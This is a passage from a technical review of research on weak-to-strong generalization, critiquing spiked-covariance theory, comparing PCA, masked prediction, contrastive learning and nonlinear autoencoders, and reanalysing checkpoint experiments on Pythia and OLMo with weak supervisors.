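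The sweep over step sizes gives the clearest evidence that training itself matters. One student started at ρ = 0.4, with an error above the supervisor's. It hardly moved with very small steps, but with steps between 0.0001 and 0.001 its error ended below the supervisor's, which is consistent with the arc argument. With steps above about 0.01, every student's error jumped to about 1.4, even from an excellent start.

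These experiments don't test the theorem's hard-concept condition, because a relevant spike gives z³ − 3z the linear trend described in the last section, with slope 3λρ². With λ = 15 and ρ = 0.65, the slope is 19, and a straight line explains about 53 per cent of the variance of the labels. The paper acknowledges that the function's derivatives are unbounded and argues that this hardly matters over the range of the inputs, but the condition on the slope is still not met.

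### A basin of fifty degrees

Since the guaranteed radii are so small, Yao and colleagues ran another simulation to measure the real size of the effective region. It uses power iteration in place of pre-training and the bounded function f(z) = 2tanh³(z). They set both ρ and γ to 0.65 and tried λ = 5, 15 and 30. After each step they computed four quantities at the current w:

- its angle from v*;
- the pull, which is the strength of the true gradient in the direction of v*;
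- the supervisor's bias φ;
- the curvature μ.

All four settled by the fourth step. The paper gives final values for the first three and shows the curvature only as a curve.

| Signal strength λ | Angle from v* | Pull | Bias φ | Pull divided by bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.1° | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.81 |
| 15 | about 49.5° | 0.245 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| 30 | about 49.5° | 0.185 | 0.218 | 0.85 |

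Yao and colleagues conclude that the effective region extends to about 50°, but that angle follows from their choice of ρ. Power iteration converges to the spike, and with ρ = 0.65 the spike's angle is arccos(0.65) = 49.5°. With ρ = 0.3, the same procedure would have converged to 72.5°. Measuring the region would require training students from many angles and seeing which succeed, and this simulation trains no students.

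The 55.1° angle at λ = 5 is harder to explain. It implies an overlap of 0.88 with the spike, while power iteration on the true covariance matrix reaches 0.998 in three steps from a typical start. A small sample could explain the lower overlap, but one small enough to give 55.1°, with about 0.87 data points per dimension, would also raise the angle at λ = 15 to about 51°.

The paper also concludes that strong signals suppress the supervisor's bias, but the ratio of the bias to the pull barely changes. A larger λ spreads the inputs out, so more of them fall where tanh is flat, and all the gradients shrink. The bias falls from 0.492 to 0.218, and the pull falls almost as fast. At λ = 5 the paper treats a bias larger than the pull as a warning sign, but the bias is larger in all three settings.

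For λ = 15 and 30, the paper relies on the curvature μ exceeding the bias φ, which it calls the fundamental condition for an effective region, but the theorem requires a stronger condition. At a correlation of 0.65, the bias must be below 0.42μ, so at λ = 15 the curvature would have to be at least 0.69. Even as τ approaches zero, the upper limit on the bias is 0.71μ, whereas the paper's discussion of this case gives it as μ.

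The condition can't hold in this simulation. The supervisor has γ = 0.65, so a region reaching out to 49.5° includes the supervisor. By the earlier argument, φ must be at least μ times the supervisor's distance from v*, or 0.84μ, which is twice the permitted amount.

The plotted curvature also seems to differ from the one in the theorem. Under the theorem's definition, μ is about 0.04 at λ = 15, far below the bias of 0.288. The plotted curve lies above the bias, so it presumably shows a less conservative measure.

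The simulation also used an increasing function, 2tanh³, whose average slope is positive, so the concept isn't hard. According to the appendix, hard concepts require functions that are not monotonic. With an increasing function, even a random start has a linear trend to follow, so the simulation could not show that pre-training is needed. The student that succeeded from ρ = 0.4, or 66°, is better evidence for a wide region, though this is only one starting alignment, and for a different function, z³ − 3z.

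### Is pre-training necessary?

The paper's abstract calls pre-training the "essential prerequisite" for weak-to-strong generalization. Several theoretical papers have students that beat their teachers without it.

Shrinkage is the simplest mechanism by which a student can outperform its teacher. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study a linear teacher and a linear student, both trained by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The inputs have no spike, and the student has no prior information about the task. Suppose the true weight vector has squared length 1 and the teacher's estimate adds an independent error of squared length 1. With plentiful data and a suitable penalty, the student learns the teacher's vector scaled by one half. Losing half the signal contributes 0.25 to the student's squared error, and the remaining half of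 the teacher's error contributes another 0.25. The total is 0.5, half the teacher's squared error.

Moniri and Hassani prove that a student can beat its teacher only if the teacher's penalty is below the best value, which is the noise variance times the number of dimensions per labelled example. In that case, a student with more examples than dimensions beats the teacher whenever its own penalty is small enough. A student with fewer examples than dimensions does so only under a further condition, and then only for an intermediate range of penalties.

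Medvedev and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result for two-layer networks with random features. The first layer of each network is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The student is much wider than the teacher and learns only from the teacher's labels, but it can have a lower error than the teacher if training stops early. Moniri and Hassani point out that the teacher in this setting is already optimally trained, so the gain does not come from correcting a badly chosen penalty.

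Neither example has the problem that pre-training solves in the single-index model. Both train only linear weights, so the squared-error loss is convex, and gradient descent can make progress from any starting point without first having to find a small effective region.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, come closer to the non-convex case. Their teacher is a linear convolutional network, and their student is a two-layer ReLU network with small random initial weights. Each input contains noise and two signals, each of which is either easy or hard. In their analogy, a dog's face is an easy signal and its tail is a hard one. The teacher does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals.

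The student can still learn the hard signals, because many inputs contain both an easy and a hard signal. The teacher labels most of these inputs correctly from the easy signal, so the student trains on the hard signal paired with the correct label. The proof requires enough such inputs. With plentiful data, the student's test error comes close to zero early in training, but in experiments it rose almost to the teacher's level when the student was trained until it fitted every weak label. With scarce data, the student can fit all the weak labels and still generalize well, provided the dataset is not too small.

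This student learns features from a random start, so neither pre-training nor a convex loss is always necessary. However, its concepts are probably easier to find than those of Yao and colleagues, because the signals are a few fixed vectors that recur across the data. For a concept with an information exponent of 3, the loss is nearly flat around a random start.

### Pre-training as features or as a subspace

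In other theories, the student's advantage from pre-training is a set of features rather than a starting direction. Wu and Sahai study classification with Gaussian features whose covariance is spiked. The teacher and the student each fit their training labels exactly, using the smallest possible weights, but only the student's features can express the target well. Depending on the parameters, the student either generalizes or does no better than random guessing. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) attributes the gain to benign overfitting, in which a model fits wrong labels exactly without much harm to its predictions elsewhere.

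In this model the features already contain the spike, so the student doesn't have to find it by PCA. Yao and colleagues note that Wu and Sahai describe these features as an idealized stand-in for pre-trained ones. Their result therefore shows what good features make possible, but not how pre-training produces them.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also includes a spiked example with fixed features. It relates the student's gain to the overlap between what the teacher failed to learn and what the student learned in pre-training, so a student with the same gaps as its teacher has no basis for correcting the teacher's errors.

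Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model the student's advantage from pre-training as something between a single direction and a full set of features. The true reward is a sum of several tasks, each depending on one direction. Pre-training gives the student an s-dimensional subspace for each task, which contains the relevant direction but doesn't identify it. This seems more realistic than a single spike, since concepts in word2vec were also spread over several eigenvectors.

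The student generates its own inputs, which lie almost entirely in the subspace for the target task, and a weak model specialized in that task scores them. The student then trains on a nonlinear transformation of the scores, which lets it learn from trends that plain SGD would miss. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about s^(3/2) examples, where s is the dimension of the subspace. With 10,000 dimensions in total and s = 100, that is about 1,000 examples. By the same kind of estimate, training the weak model with the same information about the subspace takes about 10 billion examples when the information exponent is 4.

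The theorem does not guarantee that the student finds the target direction more accurately than the weak model did. The student's alignment error can't be pushed below the weak model's, much as the supervisor's bias sets a floor in Yao and colleagues' analysis. The student can still do better on the whole reward because it also knows the other tasks. Awano and Suzuki prove that weak-to-strong training largely preserves this knowledge, provided those tasks have enough neurons. In their model, ordinary fine-tuning on the target task damages other features that point in similar directions.

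Moniri and Hassani describe a related mechanism. Their target function has an easy part, specific to the task, and a hard part shared by many tasks. The student learns the hard part in pre-training and the easy part from a teacher that could not learn the hard part.

Yao and colleagues discuss much of this work and argue that it does not contradict their own. In their view, papers such as that of Medvedev and colleagues show that weak-to-strong generalization is statistically possible without pre-training. They claim that pre-training is necessary for language models, because a randomly initialized student would get stuck.

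This reply narrows the claim to one their theory can't establish. The theory covers a single neuron trained by one-pass SGD on spiked Gaussian data. In that setting, this algorithm fails on hard concepts from a random start, but the last section described other methods that do better. A language model has many layers, many neurons and concepts of unknown difficulty. Whether it needs pre-training to outperform a weak supervisor is an empirical question, and the relevant evidence comes from the training checkpoints.

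## What masked prediction, contrastive learning and nonlinear autoencoders find in spiked data

The results so far use PCA or power iteration to model pre-training, but real models train on other objectives. BERT learned to fill in masked words, and many image models learn to match two altered copies of the same picture. If these objectives find a different direction in the same data, the detection threshold may change, and pre-training may help with tasks whose alignment ρ is low.

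The covariance matrix completely determines a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so on such data an objective can differ from PCA only in how it uses that matrix. The linear versions of masked prediction and contrastive learning that theorists have analysed differ from PCA in this way. The work on nonlinear autoencoders also changes the data, adding structure that the covariance does not capture.

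### Predicting each coordinate from the others

Wortsman and colleagues reduce masked prediction to linear regression. For each coordinate k, the learner predicts x_k as a weighted sum of the other d − 1 coordinates, with weights that minimize the squared error on the training data plus a small ridge penalty. These weights form column k of a matrix A, whose diagonal is zero because x_k is not used to predict itself. The same matrix describes a simplified attention layer that learns only how much weight each position gives to the others.

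With more samples than dimensions and a vanishing penalty, the solution is

A = I − S⁻¹D,

where S is the sample covariance matrix and D is the diagonal matrix that makes the diagonal of A zero. If v has small entries in many coordinates, the diagonal entries of D are all close to 1 − 1/α_u. A then has almost the same eigenvectors as S, and an eigenvalue ℓ of S becomes

1 − (1 − 1/α_u)/ℓ.

This expression rises with ℓ, so the top eigenvector of S is also the top eigenvector of A. Masked prediction therefore finds the same v̂ as PCA, with the same overlap.

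This explains why the two methods have the same detection threshold. Wortsman and colleagues prove that noise alone gives A a top eigenvalue of 2/(1 + √α_u), and that a spike raises it only if λ is above 1/√α_u. With two samples per dimension, the threshold is λ = 0.71, and a spike with λ = 2 raises the top eigenvalue from 0.83 to 0.87.

They also compare how well PCA and masked prediction reconstruct new data. With unlimited spiked data, PCA always has the lower error, regardless of the signal strength or the number of components it keeps. Suppose d = 1,000 and λ = 3, so the total variance is 1,003. PCA with one component leaves an error of 999, while the best masked predictor leaves about 1,000.75. The correlation between any two coordinates is about 0.003, so the other coordinates carry little information about x_k.

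This comparison favours PCA, because PCA can use x_k itself to reconstruct x_k and the masked predictor cannot. Even in pure noise, where there is nothing to learn, one principal component reduces the reconstruction error from 1,000 to 999.

With limited data, the masked predictor's error is an even poorer guide to what it has learned. At two samples per dimension and with almost no penalty, its error on new data is twice the best achievable, and about twice that of a predictor that always outputs zero. A larger penalty would improve the predictions, but even without one, the top eigenvector of A has an overlap of 0.84 with the spike for λ = 2.

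Masked prediction does better when correlations are local. Wortsman and colleagues study sequences in which neighbouring coordinates have correlation c, coordinates two steps apart have correlation c², and so on. The best prediction of x_k is then c/(1 + c²) times the sum of its two neighbours, and this leaves an error of

(1 − c²)/(1 + c²)

per coordinate. For c = 0.9 the error is about 0.10. The variance is spread over many directions, so PCA with 10 components in 200 dimensions still leaves about 0.38.

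To match the masked predictor, PCA has to keep a fixed share of all directions. According to the paper's formula, this share is about 15 per cent for c = 0.5 and just under 20 per cent for c = 0.9, and it doesn't go much higher as c approaches 1.

Masked prediction has the lower error because it uses all the eigenvectors, whereas PCA keeps only a few. It does not find better directions. Apart from the two ends of the sequence, every coordinate is equally predictable, so the entries of D are again equal and A has nearly the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix.

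### One noisy coordinate

The directions themselves differ when some coordinates are noisier than others. Ji, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning*, study this case with the covariance

Σ = λvvᵀ + diag(σ₁², …, σ_d²),

where σ_k² is the noise variance of coordinate k. Their model allows several spikes, but one is enough to show the effect.

In an example with d = 100 and λ = 3, every entry of v is 0.1, and the noise variance is 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the others. The variance is then 4.08 along v and 9.03 along the first coordinate, so PCA picks a direction close to the first coordinate. That direction's overlap with v is only 0.16. This calculation uses the true covariance, so more data would not help. If the noise variance of the first coordinate were 3 instead of 9, the overlap would be 0.98.

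A linear autoencoder learns the same direction as PCA, because copying one very noisy coordinate reduces its error more than representing the signal does.

Contrastive learning instead trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions, or views, of the same input, while keeping the representations of different inputs apart. Ji and colleagues use linear representations, measure similarity by the inner product, and add a penalty that stops the weights from growing. They make the two views by randomly assigning each coordinate to one view and setting it to zero in the other. This roughly imitates taking two random crops of an image.

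Suppose the representation is a single number, w·x. For the two views x₁ and x₂ of the same input, the average product of their representations is

E[(w·x₁)(w·x₂)] = ¼ wᵀΔ(Σ)w,

where Δ(Σ) is Σ with its diagonal set to zero. The diagonal disappears because no coordinate is ever in both views. Each pair of different coordinates is split between the views half the time, and this gives the factor of ¼. Noise that is independent across coordinates appears only on the diagonal of Σ, so the contrast removes it. In the example, every off-diagonal entry is 0.03, and the top eigenvector of Δ(Σ) is exactly v.

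The same calculation for the other methods, still with the true covariance, gives these overlaps.

| Method | Matrix whose top eigenvector it learns | Overlap with v |
|---|---|---|
| PCA or linear autoencoder | Σ | 0.16 |
| Linear autoencoder trained on masked views | Σ with its diagonal doubled | 0.12 |
| Masked prediction | I − Σ⁻¹D | 0.996 |
| Contrastive learning | Σ with its diagonal set to zero | 1 |

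Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the signal is weak enough relative to the noise, and the largest noise variance stands clearly above the next, the sine of the angle between the autoencoder's direction and v stays above a positive constant, even with unlimited data. For contrastive learning, the sine is at most of order

(log d)/d + √(d/n).

The first term comes from deleting the diagonal, which also removes a small part of the signal, λv_k² in coordinate k. The second term is ordinary sampling error.

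The advantage carries over to later tasks whose labels depend on the signal. For both regression and classification, the extra error from the contrastive representation has the same upper bound, while the extra error from the autoencoder representation stays above a constant.

Ji and colleagues also train the autoencoder on the masked views to check whether masking alone explains the gain. The autoencoder still fails because it reconstructs each view from that same view, so it can copy any coordinate that survives the mask. In the example, masking lowers the overlap from 0.16 to 0.12.

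The overlaps in the table show that masked prediction handles the noisy coordinate almost as well as contrastive learning. Masked prediction is a generative method, so the overlaps don't seem to support the paper's presentation of the result as an advantage of contrastive over generative methods. Masked prediction and contrastive learning both succeed because a coordinate can't be used to predict or match itself. The contrast with other inputs contributes little here, since the product of two independent inputs averages zero. Deleting the diagonal of the sample covariance matrix and running PCA on the rest would give the same benefit without any training.

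When the noise is equal in every coordinate, contrastive learning should do no better than PCA. The diagonal entries of the sample covariance matrix are then nearly equal, and subtracting the same number from each leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The detection threshold should therefore stay at about 1/√α_u. Ji and colleagues' bound gives little information about this threshold because it is useful only when samples far outnumber dimensions.

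Two assumptions limit how far the result applies to real data. The first is that the signal involves many coordinates. If v lay along a single coordinate, deleting the diagonal would delete the signal, and contrastive learning and masked prediction would both miss a direction that PCA finds easily. The second is that the noise is independent across coordinates. Ji and colleagues mention grass and sky in the background of photographs as examples of noise, but neighbouring pixels in a lawn are strongly correlated. Masking would not remove that kind of noise, and a contrastive learner could learn it as if it were signal.

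### Nonlinear learners on spiked data

Unlike real networks, the methods above are linear. A nonlinear model does not necessarily have a lower threshold on spiked data than a linear one. Xu and colleagues show this for the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a small generative network with one visible unit for each coordinate of the data and a separate layer of hidden units. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the observed data.

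The exact probability is hard to compute because it involves an average over all possible states of the visible units. Xu and colleagues prove that with many visible units and a fixed number of hidden ones, the training objective approaches a much simpler one that depends only on the projections of the data onto the weight vectors and the inner products between those vectors. They use this to show that an RBM begins to learn the spike at the same signal strength as PCA.

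If the hidden variable s is always +1 or −1, an RBM with Gaussian visible units and one hidden unit can generate exactly the distribution of the spiked model. But using a model that can match the data distribution does not lower the threshold.

### A second factor that the covariance doesn't show

*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) adds a second factor to the data. The first is the familiar spike, a random multiple √λ·s of v. The second is a random multiple t of another direction, which corresponds to the concept direction v* because the later task's labels depend on it. The model then shrinks the data along v* until the variance in that direction is 1, as in pure noise.

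The two factors are dependent but uncorrelated. In the main example, λ = 1, s is standard normal, and t depends only on the size of s:

- t = −√2 if |s| is below 0.674;
- t = +√2 otherwise.

Each case has probability one half, so the average of t is zero. Since s and −s give the same t, the average of s·t is also zero. The covariance matrix is therefore I + vvᵀ, which does not depend on v*.

PCA finds v once there is more than one sample per dimension, but v and v* are independent random directions, so the task alignment ρ is close to zero in high dimension. In the Gaussian model, the unlabelled data could not have helped with such a task. Masked regression and linear contrastive learning would fail here too, because they use only the covariance.

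The dependence appears in averages of products of three projections. Inputs with a large component along v, in either direction, tend to have a positive component along v*. In the example, the average of (v·x)²(v*·x) is about 0.70, compared with zero for Gaussian data. Conde Mendes and colleagues define the correlation exponent as the smallest k for which the average of sᵏt is not zero. The exponent is 2 in this example, and PCA can detect the second factor only if it is 1.

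### How a single neuron finds it

Their autoencoder has one hidden unit and reconstructs x as σ(w·x)w, where σ is the activation function. For a unit vector w, with h = w·x, the squared error is

|x|² + σ(h)² − 2hσ(h).

If σ is linear, the error becomes |x|² − h², and only the variance along w matters. If σ is the ReLU, the error is |x|² − h² when h is positive and |x|² when h is negative. Training a ReLU autoencoder therefore favors a direction in which h takes large positive values, which need not be the direction with the largest variance.

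Suppose w starts at v and turns slightly towards v*. The variance along w falls in proportion to the square of the angle. Inputs with a large component along v also tend to have a positive component along v*, which makes the positive values of h larger and moves the negative values closer to zero. This gain is proportional to the angle, so it outweighs the loss when the angle is small. With unlimited data, the best angle in the example is roughly 11 degrees, which gives an overlap of about 0.2 with v*.

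The activation has to suit the kind of dependence. With tanh, the error is the same for h and −h, so the autoencoder can't use the asymmetry that an exponent of 2 produces. Conde Mendes and colleagues also test data with an exponent of 3, where tanh succeeds and ReLU fails. The sigmoid succeeds with both exponents. The proofs of these successes cover smooth versions of the activations and a weight vector of a certain length. With a much longer vector, a suitable activation can fail.

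Training finds the visible spike v first, then the hidden factor v*. From a random start, the overlap between w and v grows exponentially, as in power iteration. For an exponent of 2, the square of that overlap then pushes w towards v*. Both steps take time proportional to log d when training follows the exact gradient. If s and t were independent, learning v would not help the network find v*, and earlier work suggests that an efficient algorithm would need about d² samples to find it.

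In principle, finding the second direction requires few additional samples. Approximate message passing, widely believed to be close to the best efficient method for such problems, starts to find both directions at the same sample size at which PCA starts to find v. In the simulations, autoencoders needed more samples than PCA to find v with every nonlinear activation tested. At 1.7 samples per dimension, the ReLU autoencoder's overlap with v* was still no better than chance.

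These thresholds for finite data were calculated with the replica method, so they are not proven. They agreed closely with simulations in 2,000 dimensions for most activations, but not for an ordinary tanh with few samples, where the discrepancy remained in larger dimensions.

### When the better model has the higher loss

The linear autoencoder always has a lower reconstruction error than the nonlinear one. For any unit vector w, the best reconstruction of x along w is (w·x)w, and an activation function can only make this worse. Training the linear autoencoder also finds the best w. In the example with 2,000 dimensions and unlimited data, the total variance is 2,001, and the reconstruction error is 1,999 for the linear autoencoder and about 1,999.98 for the ReLU autoencoder. Someone choosing between them by test loss would pick the linear one, even though it has learned nothing about v*.

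Conde Mendes and colleagues check this by using the sign of w·x to predict a label, the sign of v*·x. The linear autoencoder's direction does no better than chance, while ReLU and several other activations do substantially better. The loss can also rank nonlinear models wrongly. ReLU had a higher test loss than the smoother ELU but classified better given enough data. Adding a second hidden unit reduced the loss for every activation tested, but slightly reduced the overlap with the two directions.

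The plotted classification errors make the gain look larger than it would be for individual inputs. Each test case is the average of the roughly 50 inputs that share a label in a batch of 100, so most of the noise cancels. By a rough calculation, classifying with a direction that has an overlap of 0.2 would give an error of about 18 per cent on these averages but about 45 per cent on single inputs.

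An overlap of 0.2 could still be a useful starting point for supervised training, because when the data has no spike, a fixed starting correlation greatly reduces the number of labels SGD needs to learn a hard concept. The same may hold here, depending on how the visible spike affects the supervised loss.

The result is stronger evidence against comparing different architectures by their loss than against using the loss to monitor a single model. For the ReLU autoencoder, turning from v towards v* reduces the loss, so a lower loss goes with a better representation during that part of training.

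It is also unclear how common this kind of hidden factor is. Conde Mendes and colleagues argue that real data often contain strong dependencies that linear correlations miss, but they test the theory only on synthetic data. The example links the two factors by a strict rule, and a looser dependence would probably give a smaller overlap.

### Sorting the objectives

The table sorts the objectives by the structure they can find. Masked prediction and contrastive learning are the linear versions described above.

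| Structure in the data | Objectives that find it | Objectives that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A spike across many coordinates, with equal noise | PCA, masked prediction, contrastive learning and RBMs; nonlinear autoencoders with more data | None of those studied |
| The same spike, with one very noisy coordinate | Masked prediction, contrastive learning | PCA, linear and ReLU autoencoders |
| A spike along a single coordinate | PCA, linear autoencoders | Masked prediction, contrastive learning |
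| A factor that depends on the spike but is uncorrelated with it | Nonlinear autoencoders with a suitable activation | PCA, linear autoencoders, masked prediction, contrastive learning |

The entry for ReLU autoencoders with a noisy coordinate follows from their loss. When h is distributed symmetrically about zero, its positive values contribute half its variance, so a ReLU autoencoder favors the noisy coordinate, with its variance of 9, just as PCA does.

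The detection threshold is the PCA result that generalizes best. It stays at 1/√α_u for masked prediction and RBMs, and probably for contrastive learning with equal noise. The claim that pre-training finds the direction of greatest variance fails under uneven noise for any objective that stops coordinates from predicting themselves. The limit on alignment is specific to the Gaussian model, since a nonlinear learner can find a concept with ρ = 0 if the concept depends on the spike in the right way.

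Language models use nonlinear networks to predict tokens they can't see, so they may combine the strengths of masked prediction and nonlinear autoencoders. None of these analyses covers that combination, and Conde Mendes and colleagues leave masked and contrastive versions of their model to future work.

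## Tests on the training checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Yao and colleagues used checkpoints to measure how much pre-training a language model needs before it can outperform a weak supervisor. They trained a separate student from each of 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, two openly documented models with about 7 billion parameters each. The supervisors were models from the same families with about 1 billion parameters.

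The task was to pick the better of two responses to a user. The two datasets were CAI-Harmless, which concerns harmlessness, and a part of HH-RLHF that concerns helpfulness. Yao and colleagues divided each into three sets of 4,000 examples. They used the first, with its true labels, to train "ceiling" models, which show what perfect supervision would achieve. The supervisor labeled the second set for the student, and the third was for testing. Each student saw its training set once, in batches of 16, for a total of 250 updates. The reported accuracies are averages over five random seeds.

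Pythia-6.9B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so 4,000 labels amount to about one labelled example per dimension.

### From checkpoint numbers to training steps

The curves have the same general shape for both models and both datasets. Students from early checkpoints (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) do worse than the supervisor. Accuracy then rises above the supervisor's before levelling off and fluctuating. Yao and colleagues call the change a phase transition.

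Checkpoint numbers are a poor guide to how suddenly a change happened, because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved the model at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Checkpoint | Training step | Tokens read | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
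| 11th | 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% |
| 12th | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 15th | 4,000 | 8.4 billion | 2.8% |
| 50th | 39,000 | 82 billion | 27% |
| 154th | 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

The first 15 checkpoints take up about 10 per cent of an axis marked in checkpoints but cover less than 3 per cent of training, so the flat stretch looks more than three times as long as it was. The rise that follows is not distorted, because its checkpoints are evenly spaced. Yao and colleagues describe the rise as progressive but do not say at which step it ends. A rise over ten checkpoints would take 10,000 steps and 21 billion tokens, which is quick compared with the whole run but too gradual to call a jump.

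The OLMo tests used the first 100 checkpoints and then every fifth one up to the 962nd. This rule gives about 272 checkpoints, not 317, so the spacing of the later checkpoints is uncertain.

A difference in training compute explains the early failure. The supervisor was presumably the finished Pythia-1B, which had read 300 billion tokens, while the student at step 4,000 had read 8.4 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, the 6.9B student, though larger, has had less training than its supervisor until about step 18,000.

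The published curves also leave out the ceiling models, which are students trained on true labels. If these students fail at the same early checkpoints, the model can't yet learn the task from 4,000 examples, and the failure has little to do with weak supervision.

The detection threshold is unlikely to explain the delay. By step 4,000 the model had been trained on about 4.1 million sequences, or 1,000 for each of its 4,096 dimensions. With that much data, PCA would begin to detect any spike with strength λ above about 0.03. The dominant directions that Yao and colleagues cite in support of their model imply a far larger λ. This is only a rough comparison, because text is not a set of independent Gaussian vectors. But if the spiked model applies at all, the delay probably reflects the time needed to align the weights with the spike, rather than the time needed to gather enough data to detect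 it.

### Why the plateau fluctuates

Yao and colleagues attribute the late fluctuations to the noise floor of the weak labels. Their theorem contains such a floor, but it limits how close a single student gets to the concept during its own training, whereas the curve plots hundreds of different students. A constant bias in the labels could lower the performance of all of them without causing fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next.

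Their linear probes were fitted to the original labels, and probe accuracy also rises early and then fluctuates. Weak labels are therefore probably not the main cause of this pattern.

Some of the fluctuation may be ordinary sampling error. At an accuracy of 70 per cent, 4,000 test examples give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, although students tested on the same examples share part of that error. Numerical precision could also contribute for Pythia. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) mentions a known issue with the 16-bit arithmetic used in Pythia's training, which is why it ran the models at 32 bits.

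The base models may also generalize differently from one checkpoint to the next. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch back and forth between ways of generalizing, such as following the examples in a prompt and relying on memorized patterns. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model generalized consistently better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. Another family, Apertus, showed similar switches even though its scores on common datasets were stable. If OLMo-7B behaves the same way, the fluctuations could reflect what each checkpoint has learned.

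### Probe accuracy and evaluation loss

To connect the curves with linear representations, Yao and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each checkpoint's last-layer activations at the last token of each text. They then compared the probe's accuracy with that of the weakly supervised student. They used the evaluation loss, which measures how well the checkpoint predicts text, as a rival predictor of the student's accuracy.

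In the table, R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. Spearman's coefficient compares only the rankings. It is negative for the loss because a lower loss is better.

| Model and task | Probe: R² | Probe: Spearman | Loss: R² | Loss: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.662 | 0.600 | 0.370 | −0.512 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.898 | 0.755 | 0.261 | −0.621 |
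| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.440 | 0.663 | 0.448 | −0.491 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.560 | 0.395 | 0.349 | −0.467 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the probe is substantially more predictive than the loss. This holds for Pythia on both measures, but the evidence for OLMo is mixed, since the loss has a slightly higher R² on helpfulness and a stronger rank correlation on harmlessness.

R² also puts the loss at a disadvantage. A language model's loss typically falls most steeply at the start of training, when the students are still failing, so a straight line fits the relationship badly. Comparing rankings instead avoids this problem, and on Pythia and harmlessness it shrinks the probe's lead over the loss from 0.90 against 0.26 to 0.76 against 0.62.

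Another reason to expect the probe to do better early on is that the loss depends on the model's readout, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each word. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia's readout reorganizes between about steps 512 and 1,600. Around that time, linear probes could already detect from the hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's outputs did not yet show it. A probe bypasses the readout, and so does a student with a new output layer. The probe could therefore track the student better than the loss does without any one direction being special.

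The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The probe plots cover only the first 50 checkpoints, and the loss correlations seem to as well, since seven of their eight printed p-values match the R² values for 50 points. For Pythia, this leaves out everything after step 39,000. Biderman and colleagues found a marked change after step 65,000, when accuracy in their larger models began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data.

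Much of the correlation within the first 50 checkpoints could come from a single step up in both accuracies. Suppose 15 checkpoints score low on both measures and 35 score high, with no correlation within either group. If the gap between the groups is five times the spread within them, R² is about 0.71, and if it is ten times the spread, R² is about 0.91. Spearman's coefficient would be about 0.63, give or take 0.06. Pythia's value for helpfulness is 0.60, no higher than the step alone would produce. Its value for harmlessness, 0.76, is probably too high to come from the step alone, but a gradual rise in both accuracies would be enough to explain it.

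The very small p-values don't strengthen the evidence, because they assume that successive snapshots of one training run are independent observations. They are also for R², not the rank correlation. For OLMo on harmlessness, the reported p-value is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, but a Spearman coefficient of 0.395 over 50 points would have a p-value of about 0.005 even if the points were independent.

### Frozen features or fine-tuning

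The meaning of the probe correlation depends on how the students were trained, which Yao and colleagues describe inconsistently. Their main text describes training only a new linear output layer on a frozen backbone, but the appendix describes fine-tuning the models with a learning rate of 0.00001.

If the backbone was frozen, the student and the probe are both linear classifiers on features from the same checkpoint, and they differ mainly in whether they learn from weak or true labels. Features that separate the classes well will help both, so a strong correlation is unsurprising.

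A frozen backbone would also make the training problem convex, as in the random-feature and ridge-regression theories. Pre-training would then matter because it supplies good features rather than a starting direction.

Yao and colleagues seem more likely to have fine-tuned the whole network than to have frozen the backbone. The learning rate is typical for updating a whole network and low for a new output layer. They also mention months of computation, whereas with a frozen backbone they could have computed the features once per checkpoint and reused them for every seed. If they did fine-tune the network, the correlation is more informative, since training could have changed the features, and the theory's non-convex setting is at least relevant. The correlation would still show only that checkpoints with better features learn better when fine-tuned.

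### How the spectrum changes during pre-training

The experiments do not measure λ, ρ or any eigenvalue in Pythia or OLMo. The spiked model predicts flat early performance followed by a rise and a plateau, but so do many other accounts of learning.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran 15,000 web text sequences through checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, a later generation than the OLMo-7B in the student experiments. For each checkpoint, they measured the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the last token's representation in the last layer.

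Two numbers summarize the eigenvalues. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of each direction's share of the variance. It equals k if k directions share the variance equally and is lower when a few directions dominate. The decay exponent a comes from a fit that assumes the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−a). A larger a means that the variance is more concentrated.

The loss fell almost steadily during training, but the spectrum went through three phases:

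- **Warmup.** While the learning rate ramps up, the representations collapse onto a few dominant directions. Text generated by early checkpoints is repetitive and ignores its context.
- **Expansion.** The effective rank grows two- to threefold. The model's predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data, and this match peaks near the end of the phase.
- **Compression.** Variance concentrates along the leading directions again. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, makes most of its gains here.

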